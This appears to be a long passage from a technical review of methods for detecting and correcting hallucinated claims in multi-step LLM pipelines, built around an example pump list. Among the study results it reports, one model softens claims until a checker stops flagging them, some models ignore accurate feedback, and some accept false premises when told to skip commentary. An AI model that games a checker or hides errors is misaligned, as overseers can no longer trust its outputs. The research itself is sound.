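For answers written with retrieved documents, Li and Flanigan (2024) use a version of RAC that labels each claim "True", "False" or "Not Mentioned", corrects the false ones and keeps the rest. Deleting the "Not Mentioned" claims gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

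The cardiology pipeline in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) works similarly. GPT-5.4 answers a question about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compares each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages and labels it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrites only the refuted claims, in up to three rounds.

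Keeping claims that the source doesn't mention makes sense when the source is a handful of search results. A true statement about heart disease may be missing from five short passages because the search returned the wrong ones. Li and Flanigan also scored their answers for truth, so deleting a true but unmentioned fact would have lowered their scores.

The pump list is different because the model has the whole note. Correcting only contradictions would leave the invented installation date in the list. RAC's preliminary result is therefore not a reason to keep unmentioned claims when the model has the complete input. If the input is too long for the prompt and the model sees only extracts, the result is again a reason to keep them, and a second search should come before any deletion.

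AtomCite has access to the whole document and deletes claims much more readily. It keeps a claim that the cited page supports. If the cited page doesn't support the claim but a page within two pages of it does, the system changes the citation. Otherwise it removes the claim. When the image and the extracted text contradict each other, it keeps the claim and flags it, because Qian and colleagues did not want uncertainty to cause silent deletions.

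On the audited errors, this policy acted on 97.2% to 98.6% of the wrong citations and retained 88.0% to 94.7% of the correct ones, depending on the model. The retention figures count only claims whose original citation was correct, so they leave out supported claims that were cited to the wrong page. For about 31% of wrong-page citations, the right page lay outside the search range, so the system would remove the claim even though the document supports it. A check on a subtask output could make the same mistake if it compared each claim only with the passage the draft cited.

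### What mistaken flags do to an answer

Masimov and colleagues ran their pipeline 1,920 times on 160 questions, using four retrieval settings, then audited all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass. A clinician confirmed the final list of true hallucinations.

| Result of the audit | Refuted claims |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
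| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Depending on the retrieval setting, 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags were true hallucinations, compared with 66% when George and Stuhlmüller inspected GPT-4's critiques by hand.

The checker accepted 14,274 claims, and a blind review of a sample suggested that about 3.2% of them were wrong. The 235 correct claims it mistakenly refuted were therefore roughly 1.7% of all the correct claims it accepted or refuted. Because nearly all the claims were correct, even this low false alarm rate produced almost as many false alarms as detections.

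After grouping repeated flags of the same claim, the audit found 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted. Rewriting turned 15 of these claims into errors and weakened another 17. In the final answers, the checker still refuted 49 genuine errors, and the correction had introduced 17 of those errors (35%).

The pipeline was still useful. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error of this kind. Counted in claims, errors fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six. The paper describes the reduction as roughly tenfold, but it compares 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. Neither figure includes errors that the checker accepted.

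Requiring a second model to agree would have prevented many of the mistaken corrections. Masimov and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 606 claims, with the same retrieved passages and checking prompt. It also refuted 234 of the 284 claims that had been flagged correctly, but only 113 of the 235 flagged by mistake. If the pipeline had rewritten a claim only when both models refuted it, the share of true hallucinations among the flagged claims would have risen from 47% to 61%, but 50 of the hallucinations originally flagged would have been missed.

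In theory, deleting a claim only when two unrelated models both reject it would work better. In the example with 100 claims, a second independent check with the same rates would cut wrong deletions from 9 to 0.9 and correct ones from 7 to 4.9. Correct deletions would far outnumber wrong ones, but the share of remaining claims that are supported would be 94.6%, lower than with one check. The benefit will usually be smaller in practice because real checks are not independent. GPT-5.4 repeated nearly half of the first checker's mistakes.

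### A joint score for support and preservation

RARR, a correction method by Gao, Dai and colleagues (2023), writes questions about a text, searches the web for answers, and edits the text where the evidence disagrees with it. It is evaluated with a score that combines how well the edited text is supported with how similar it is to the draft. Both measures are needed because a method could do well on the first by deleting claims indiscriminately, and on the second by leaving the draft unchanged.

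Attribution, A, is the average share of sentences in the revised text that the retrieved evidence supports. Preservation, P, depends on whether the revision keeps the original intent and on how many characters it changes:

P = I × max(0, 1 − L/N)

I is 1 if a reader judges that the revision keeps the original's intent and 0 if not, L is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns the original into the revision, and N is the length of the original. The joint score is the harmonic mean of A and P, 2AP/(A + P), which is low if either is low. An empty text has a preservation score of zero, so its joint score is also zero. Unlike HalluClean's revision success rate, the joint score needs no reference answer.

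The score also penalizes necessary deletions. Claims 5 and 6 make up about 37% of the characters in the pump list, so a perfect correction would have an attribution of 1 but a preservation of only 0.63, for a joint score of 0.77. Deleting claim 4 as well would lower the joint score to 0.60, so the score still ranks the two corrections correctly. For a list, however, the share of unsupported claims removed and the share of supported claims kept are clearer measures to report.

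Later tests of RARR show both dangers. Li and Flanigan ran it on biographies by GPT-3.5 and measured the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. RARR raised the share from 78.9% to 79.6% when GPT-3.5 had written from memory, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.5% when GPT-3.5 had written with search results. Deletion alone would rarely lower the share, so RARR's edits probably introduced new errors. In Qian and colleagues' test with planted citation errors, an adapted version of RARR kept 94.0% of the correct claims but acted on only 15.7% of the errors, and the share of correct citations rose only from 34.3% to 36.8%. Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods, and RARR was not designed to repair page numbers.

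### A deletion threshold with a guarantee

A check can give each claim a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, then delete the claims that score below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction to choose the threshold.

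Suppose that in the pump list, claims 1 to 3 score 0.9 or more, claim 4 scores 0.6, claim 5 scores 0.7 and claim 6 scores 0.3. The lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim is just above 0.7. It also deletes claim 4, the real shutdown, which scored lower than claim 5, the invented cause.

The developer then needs n lists whose claims people have already labelled:

1. Find the lowest safe threshold for each list.
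2. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted error rate α, choose the threshold in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Delete every claim in a new list that scores below it.

With 50 labelled lists and an error rate of 20%, this is the 41st threshold. If the new list comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible positions. The chance that the chosen threshold is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or 80.4%. In general:

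P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new list must be statistically indistinguishable from the labelled ones. It holds on average across lists, not for any particular list. An empty list also counts as correct, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many supported claims the threshold removes.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on final answers by GPT-4, with 50 examples from each of three datasets. They checked the claims against facts they could find with Google, not against a task input. The best confidence score was based on how often a claim appeared in five other answers to the same question. On biographies, the share of answers without any false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method deleted about half of the claims. On maths problems, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method deleted only about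 10% of the claims.

Later studies found much higher costs. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the method to answers that a model wrote after several rounds of search. These are their results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions:

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, answers fully supported |
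|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, the method met the 95% target mainly by returning empty answers. More than a quarter of the few non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

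The study's small size probably made the method delete more supported claims. Each run used only 30 labelled answers, and for a 95% target the formula selects the 30th threshold, which is the strictest. A single bad answer in the labelled set could therefore determine how much the method deleted from every other answer. The confidence score was also crude. It measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved text, so a false claim about the right topic can score well.

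Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to checking against a task input in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, because both the writer and the scorer could have a reference text. They found the same loss of content at strict targets. The guarantee also failed when its assumption didn't hold. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from a different model, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Including similar false claims in the labelled set restored the target accuracy but left more answers empty. A developer would therefore need new labelled examples after changing the model, the extraction prompt or the kind of document.

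Chen and colleagues propose a measure that suits pipelines well. They count how many of the answers that contained enough correct information for the task before filtering still do afterwards. A pump list that has lost claim 4 would fail this test.

#### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting one claim can also make another unclear. In claim 4, the pump was switched off "that afternoon", and the date is in claim 1. If the correction deletes claim 1, readers of claim 4 can't tell which afternoon it means.

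*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. The method keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on, and sets the threshold for these connected groups instead of single claims. The guarantee then applies to the whole remaining chain, in which every step must follow from the problem, accepted knowledge and earlier steps.

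On maths problems, this method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% accuracy. GPT made errors on 28% of the problems when it started from scratch. With an accuracy target of 95%, it made errors on 10% when it continued from chains filtered by this method, compared with 26% when the filter treated each claim separately.

Building the graph takes another model call, which can go wrong. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and for biographies it produced graphs that made no sense, because most facts about a person don't depend on one another. The same is true of many extracted lists, where it is simpler to make each claim stand on its own. In this example, that means writing the date into claim 4.

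### Finding facts that have disappeared

A developer could ask another model whether a corrected output has lost anything important, but models are bad at detecting such losses. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from each of 293 copies of accurate notes, and added or altered a fact in another 202. A model acting as judge received the consultation transcript and one note at a time.

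The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, varying the instructions, the answer format and the number of votes. They measured how often a judge gave the faulty note a lower score than the accurate one, where guessing would give 0.50. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. Judging whether a single note had an omission was even harder. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the accurate notes.

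The judge model probably misses omissions because they leave no text to examine. It can check an invented allergy in a note against the transcript, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for a real allergy that was left out. More votes and better wording helped little. One instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of the accurate notes.

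Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this:

| Method | Notes with an omission detected | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps: list the facts, grade their importance, check each one, and flag the note if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call with instructions to list and check the facts, and room for long reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

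The single call detected more and cost about a tenth as much when each consultation had one note. But the separate steps named the missing fact, which a correction needs to restore it.

The list helped, but checking each fact separately helped more. In a smaller test, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on omissions without the list and 0.634 with it. Checks that gave a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact reached 0.786. Single omissions are hard to detect from an overall score because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average.

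Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. It caught only 7% of those where the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a reader may still find the information there. Fox and colleagues use a judge of this type in their production evaluations, and one of them, a physician, reviewed the disagreements between methods. The task was also much harder than checking a short list. In Zhang's test with short reference answers, Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all omissions with this method, and the three-sentence pump note is closer to that case than to a full consultation.

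A correction step still has the original draft, which Fox and colleagues' judges lacked, so a program can compare the numbered claims before and after correction and list the deleted ones. The model then doesn't have to detect what is missing. It can check each deleted claim against the note in a fresh call, and the program can restore any claim for which the model finds a supporting sentence. For claim 4, that sentence is "The pump was switched off that afternoon." Finding facts that were never in the draft would still require a list drawn from the note itself.

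## Why invented facts survive correction

A correction can keep every supported claim in the pump list and still leave claim 6, the installation in 2009. This can happen in four ways:

| What goes wrong | What the corrected list contains |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't flag the claim | "It was installed in 2009" |
| The model flags the claim but doesn't remove it | "It was installed in 2009", despite a critique pointing out that the note gives no date |
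| The model makes the claim vaguer | "The pump was old" |
| The model adds a new unsupported fact while rewriting | "It was installed in 2012", or "The seal had worn out with age" |

The top two rows produce the same list, so a developer who wants to know what went wrong has to save the critique too.

No study discussed here counts all four outcomes when a model corrects its own subtask output. The closest figures come from Masimov and colleagues, who had one model write cardiology answers and another check them. Their audit followed 59 distinct false claims that the checker had flagged at least once. Correction fixed 38, weakened eight and turned four into other errors. Six still failed the check after the last round, one stayed the same, and two had different outcomes in different runs.

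The checker probably missed more errors than it correctly flagged. An estimated 3.2% of the claims it accepted were wrong, or about 452 (plausible range 95 to 963), compared with the 284 it correctly flagged. But all five errors that the clinician found in the blind review were near misses rather than pure inventions like claim 6. One, for example, gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

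Repeating the whole process three times caught 71% to 80% of the 59 false claims, compared with 36% to 41% for a single run. Each run seems to have started from a new draft, so a single run may have missed some claims because its draft didn't contain them.

### The argument that a second look adds nothing

These failures may occur because the model writes a new answer influenced by its draft instead of checking the draft. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that this is usually the case. In their view, a model given only the question and its own answer can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer, because it has received no new information.

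Let X be the question, Y the right answer and A the model's first answer, and let H stand for uncertainty. A given model produces A from X and some random choices, so A contains no information about Y that X lacks:

H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

To test the idea, Tao and colleagues had models and people answer the same questions twice. The second time, they saw the question with an earlier answer and could agree or disagree with it. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change relative to the first score, with a minus sign for a worse result:

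| Task | Five models | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 709 multiple-choice maths questions | −1.8% to +0.6% | +6.0% |
| 250 questions about the timing of events in a text | −3.0% to +2.2% | +4.7% |
| Guessing the star rating of 908 film reviews | −29.2% to −5.1% | +17.8% |

People and Claude started with almost the same accuracy on the maths questions, at 83.0% and 82.9%. People's accuracy rose to 88.0%, while Claude's fell to 81.5%. Two newer models, which Tao and colleagues tested only on maths, also got slightly worse: GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

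Tao and colleagues also express the change in bits, as log₂(p₂/p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a right answer before and after revision. A fall from 75% to 74% is a loss of about 0.02 bits. They acknowledge that on the maths questions this measure is accuracy on a different scale, so it adds no separate evidence for the theory.

The wording of the second prompt explains part of the harm. Inviting a model to agree or disagree may encourage it to make changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the ratings still got worse, but by less.

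#### Detecting an error and repairing it

A revision can fail because the model didn't detect the error or because it couldn't produce a better answer. Tao and colleagues measured these two causes separately. On the maths questions, models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish wrong answers from right ones. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

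The researchers then told each model whether its maths answer was right, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its old answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2%, but GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, Mistral 17.1% and Llama 16.8%. The last two did worse than guessing, presumably because they often repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong. The feedback was more useful for protecting right answers, and the models kept at least 97% of those.

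Claim 6 should be much easier to repair, because the model can delete the false installation date without finding the true one, as long as the prompt permits deletion. For invented facts, detection is therefore likely to matter more than repair.

### Rereading when the input holds the answer

The people in the experiment improved even though they had no outside information either, so a lack of it can't be the whole reason the models didn't. The equation shows that the first answer adds no information to the question, but not that the first answer used all the information in the question.

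In the pump task, X includes the engineer's note, which is enough to determine which claims it supports, so there is little or no uncertainty left to reduce. The model invented the date because it failed to keep to the note, and rereading the note could in principle correct the error. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes repeated attempts from adding a new source. Rereading the note is a repeated attempt, but it gives the model another chance to use a source it already had.

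Models can fail to correct themselves even when they have the source text. The questions about the timing of events came with a text, and the prompt told the model to use only that text and to answer "unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer. Over ten runs, four of the five models did no better when they revised than when they answered again. Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%, a statistically significant gain, although the paper states that no model gained significantly. GPT-4 also had the abstracts, but a general self-critique raised the reported hallucinations per summary from 1.55 to 2.13.

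#### Tasks that are easy to check

Working out the timing of events may be as hard the second time as the first. Revision should help more when checking an answer is easier than finding one, and Stav and colleagues found clear gains on one such task, satisfiability problems. In these, the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every given condition holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions, which are all in the prompt.

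Without outside feedback, Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0% correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across five models, revision removed an average of 66% of the errors. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that models can't improve by rereading. Some of the gain may come from instructions on how to check each condition, which only the second prompt includes. Kamoi and colleagues warn about such comparisons.

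Revision also turned right answers into wrong ones on only a few of these problems, at most 2.1%, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question sets. These are percentages of all problems, including those the model first got wrong. As a share of initially right answers, the two worst cases are about 6% for Mistral Large and 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Stav and colleagues then looked at 23 types of task within a harder reasoning benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each type from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. Some examples:

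| Task type | Ease of checking | Reasoning needed | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (matching people to attributes from clues) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Counting objects | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Sorting words | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Recommending films | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

The average gain rose with ease of checking, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its correlation with reasoning was 0.54. For individual models, the correlation with ease of checking ranged from 0.13 to 0.68 and was significant for three of the five. The bracket task was the easiest to check but gained little, so the ease-of-checking score is only a rough guide to the gain.

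These results bear indirectly on grounding. The conditions of a satisfiability problem are a kind of task input, so checking an answer against them is similar to comparing claim 6 with a three-sentence note. But Stav and colleagues did not test summarization or other long-form writing, and a long report would be harder to check than a list of conditions.

#### When the draft affects how the model reads the input

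Seeing the draft may also bias the check. In *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, a paper on image captions, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that looks at the input and the draft together may read the draft's invented details into the input and then endorse them in its feedback. Their input was usually a picture rather than a text, but they were testing whether the input supported the draft, not whether the draft was true of the world.

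They had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B describe photographs and measured how often a caption mentioned an object that wasn't there:

| Method | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0% |
| Feedback from a model that sees the picture and the caption together | 8.0% |
| Feedback based on separate lists of facts from the picture and the caption | 7.0% |
| Separate lists, with the riskiest claims picked out by a formula | 5.0% |

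The rise from 7.0% to 8.0% is small, since the uncorrected figure varied by about 0.8 points between runs. A more direct test used 1,000 photographs that lacked an object people would expect in the scene. The missing object appeared in the feedback in 5.0% of cases when the model was given the picture and caption together, and in 2.0% with the full method.

For a text pipeline, this suggests listing the note's facts about the pump before the model sees the draft. But the formula for picking out risky claims, r = (1 − s) + λc, would need care. Here s is the claim's support in the list of facts from the input, c is its strongest conflict with that list, and λ sets the weight of conflicts. Claim 6, the invented installation date, conflicts with nothing, so its risk depends only on its support. But the method also lets a claim gain some support from other claims about the same object, so claim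 4, the pump's real shutdown, could make claim 6 look safer. If claim 4 had full support and claim 6 received half of it, the risk of claim 6 would fall from 1 to 0.5.

### Errors that the model can recognize but leaves alone

A model may leave claim 6 unflagged even if it would have flagged the same claim in someone else's draft. *Self-Correction Bench* found that language models have a blind spot for their own errors. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which therefore recommends reviewing a draft in a fresh session but did not measure whether this removes the blind spot. Presenting the draft as someone else's work is not a complete remedy. The prompts in Tao and colleagues' experiment described the earlier answer as another annotator's, and the models still gained almost nothing.

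The rest of the prompt can also discourage a correction. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim, such as a request to summarize Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity. (Einstein won the prize for work on the photoelectric effect.) They gave eight models each request by itself, then placed it in an ordinary task with background, a required format and an instruction such as "no additional commentary needed".

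GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the false claims in bare requests, but went along with 89.6% of those same claims in at least one version of the longer task. Across the eight models, this suppression rate ranged from 19.3% to 89.6%. These rates are higher than they would be for a single request, because each claim had up to ten versions and one failure was enough to count. In a separate test of the task's individual ingredients, GPT-5.1 accepted 30.0% of the false claims without hedging when the task combined all the ingredients, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%.

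That test also showed which instructions did the most harm. Across six models, telling the model to leave out extra commentary raised unhedged acceptance by an average of 10.1 points, and a length limit raised it by 8.9. Combining all the ingredients raised it by 32.6. Acceptance also depended on phrasing. GPT-5.1's rate was 18.3% with a mild instruction to avoid extra explanation, but 61.0% with a request that included "no need to verify the basics".

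Chen and colleagues tested an instruction to check facts on two models, and it helped only one. With the instruction, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 20.5% of 134 claims that it had previously let through. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 39.6% of the same claims without the instruction and 38.1% with it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information needed to identify the error but don't use it. The earlier corrections support this, since a model that corrects a claim in one setting must contain some of that information. The measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B are less convincing. The model assigned the false wording similar probabilities in both settings, with a correlation of 0.96, but the same words would probably produce similar figures even if the model hadn't detected the error.

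The experiment concerns world knowledge and users' false statements, not a model's own additions to a document, but correction prompts often contain the same kinds of instruction. "Return a short, clean list and nothing else" is mostly about format and gives the model little guidance on checking. The longer pump prompt also forbids commentary, but the model's main task there is to give a verdict on each claim, and it can answer DELETE. That should reduce the risk, though nobody has tested it.

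### Feedback that the model does not apply

A model can also receive a correct criticism and fail to act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under unusually favourable conditions. A model answered questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Whenever it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

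Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the score they could have reached by applying all the feedback. Another model, o4-mini, then sorted the remaining errors by cause. It attributed most of them to the answering model's resistance to clear and accurate feedback:

| Question set | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
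|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 100% | 100% |

Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels. Some of the percentages are probably based on very few problems. For example, the 85.7% on GPQA would match six out of seven.

Jiang and colleagues could not determine why models resist correction. Models that were more confident in their first answers did not resist more, and neither familiar topics nor longer reasoning explained the pattern. Different models also got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, a model often kept returning to the same one or two options. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those it had already tried improved accuracy, but not enough to reach the target.

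None of these questions tested whether an input supported a claim, so the percentages don't apply to the pump list. After the feedback, the model still had to find a right answer, which is harder than deleting a date. In Wadhwa and colleagues' summary revisions, where the prompt included the source, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the feedback points. The six cardiology claims that still failed after three rounds show that the problem can also occur with source material. If the model returns only verdicts and a program deletes every claim marked DELETE, none of those claims can stay in the list.

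### Vaguer claims and new inventions

A vaguer claim contains less for a checker to flag. In the cardiology audit, correction most often made claims vaguer when the guideline passages neither supported nor directly contradicted them but another source confirmed them. By the definition used for the pump list, these claims are unsupported but true. Of 18 such claims, the correction weakened 11 and fully fixed only three. Masimov and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 tended to soften these claims until the checker stopped flagging them.

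They regard this as safe but wasteful, which is reasonable for a medical answer if the original statement was correct. It is less safe in a pipeline that should use only the note, because a checker that looks only for contradictions would accept "The pump was old".

Vague wording is also hard to score. Chen and colleagues count a response as a success if it quietly leaves out a false claim, but as a failure if it builds on the claim and adds a hedge such as "reportedly". When people checked 200 of the judge model's labels, 68% of the disagreements were about the boundary between these two categories. An evaluation of a correction prompt should therefore give the judge correctly labeled examples of weakened claims, so that it doesn't count "the pump was old" as a deletion.

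Rewriting introduces new invented facts. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a photograph shows a wakeboarder holding a tow rope, with no boat in view. The model wrote that the rope was attached to a boat when asked for a free description, but described the other end as out of sight when asked to list separate facts. In a wider test with pairs of objects that often appear together, free descriptions mentioned the absent object of a pair about 2.6 times as often as lists did.

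Revision can strengthen this tendency towards typical content. On the maths questions, Tao and colleagues compared the meaning of each explanation with the average of several fresh explanations by the same model. After revision, all five models' explanations were closer to that average, while people's were slightly further away. If descriptions of pumps usually include an installation date, a model that rewrites the whole list might delete 2009 and then supply another year. The pump example is a guess, but it is another reason to have the model return verdicts or small edits instead of a full rewrite.

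### False facts learned during training

Some invented facts may come from reasoning the model wrote during training. In one common type of training, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. The reward also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* describes tests of this effect on six open models, using general-knowledge questions and questions about a set of stories and articles.

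The researchers collected false facts from reasoning that had led to a correct answer. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose it at later stages of training. On average, the rate rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions that weren't part of the training.

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its effect on the model's later answers. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself in the next line and still become more likely to choose Arizona later. In each of the six models, the effects of retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points. Models also became less likely to reject false facts. After the training step that had rewarded the false fact, they chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the right answer.

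The probability of generating the false statements also rose, which matters because a model that chooses a false option in a test might not write it unprompted. GPT-4.1-mini classified 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning as containing a false fact, depending on the model and the questions.

This study concerns knowledge that a model stores during training, not its use of a document in the prompt. It is most relevant to corrections that rely on memory, because a model that has learned a false fact may confirm it. The pump list is still checked against the note, whatever the model remembers. Running the pipeline doesn't change the model, so claim 6 has no lasting effect there. It could have one if a developer later trains a model on complete records of successful runs, because those records would still contain the draft with the 2009 date, even if the correction had removed that date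 from the list.

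## Correcting each step before the next one uses it

An invented fact that survives correction can do more damage at the next step. If a model invents the claim that a pump was installed in 2009, it may write "an ageing pump" in a timeline and then give the pump's age as the reason for the shutdown in the final report. The report may no longer include the year, so a corrector would have no date to check against the source note.

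A pipeline can correct its outputs in three places:

| Where the correction runs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | No step builds on an unchecked output | It costs the most, and every pass may delete supported claims |
| After the steps that gather facts | The claims are still short and close to the source | It misses anything that later steps invent, such as a cause |
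| Once, at the end | It costs the least and covers the text that people read | Earlier steps have already combined and reworded the claims |

### How invented facts add up

Suppose that each of five steps has a 10% chance of adding an invented fact, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one invented fact is 41%. A correction that catches 60% of them lowers the chance at each step to 4% and the total to 18.5%. With p for the chance at each step, c for the share that correction removes and k for the number of steps:

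P(at least one left) = 1 − [1 − p(1 − c)]ᵏ

The formula assumes that correction never adds an invented fact of its own. Other arrangements give these results:

| Correction | Calculation | Runs with an invented fact left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41.0% |
| After the first two steps, catching 60% | 1 − 0.96² × 0.9³ | 32.8% |
| Once at the end, catching 30% | 1 − 0.93⁵ | 30.4% |
| Once at the end, catching 60% | 1 − 0.96⁵ | 18.5% |
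| After every step, catching 60% | 1 − 0.96⁵ | 18.5% |

By this arithmetic, a final check that caught 60% of invented facts would do as well as a check after every step. Correcting earlier is worth the extra checks only if invented facts become harder to catch later or lead to further errors, and the formula leaves out both effects.

Real steps are rarely independent, partly because some inputs are harder than others. If half of the notes had a 20% risk at every step and the other half had none, the average risk would still be 10%, but only 34% of runs would contain an invented fact, and those runs would contain more invented facts on average. An early invention can also cause later ones, which is why *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows individual claims from one model to the next and treats their errors as a linked sequence.

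Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed false facts through the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The questions concerned technical standards for the internet, and some contained about three planted errors each. The table covers reasoning that ended in a hallucinated answer:

| Source of the false fact | Average number | Accepted | Corrected | Rejected |
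|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in the question | 2.95 | 25.9% | 28.9% | 45.1% |
| Added by the model, question with planted errors | 5.25 | 56.0% | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Added by the model, question without errors | 6.73 | 45.6% | 41.7% | 12.8% |

The model accepted its own false facts about twice as often as the planted ones. Choosing only failed answers doesn't explain this, because the model also accepted 73.7% of its own false facts in reasoning that led to a right answer, though it made fewer than one per question there. However, the two kinds of error may have differed in difficulty. The model sometimes recognized a planted error but still invented more facts to fit the question.

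Lu and colleagues also edited the reasoning partway through. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of cases changed from a hallucinated outcome to a correct one. Edits near the start had more effect than later ones. A pipeline with separate prompts has an advantage here because it can pass the corrected output to the next step without the reasoning that produced the error.

### Checks at each handoff or one check at the end

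Singh and Pawar provide the most direct comparison of where to place checks. In their financial pipeline, one model extracted figures, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report and a fourth reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first model's output and ran the pipeline in three ways. In the version with checks at each handoff, a program compared the figures with reference values and flagged the ones for the next model to correct.

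| Result | No check | One check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% overstates the value of early placement. The final check could flag errors, but no model then revised the report, so the check could not lower the percentage. All the errors also entered at the first step, where an early check has the greatest advantage. As in the detection test, the program also had the correct figures to compare with.

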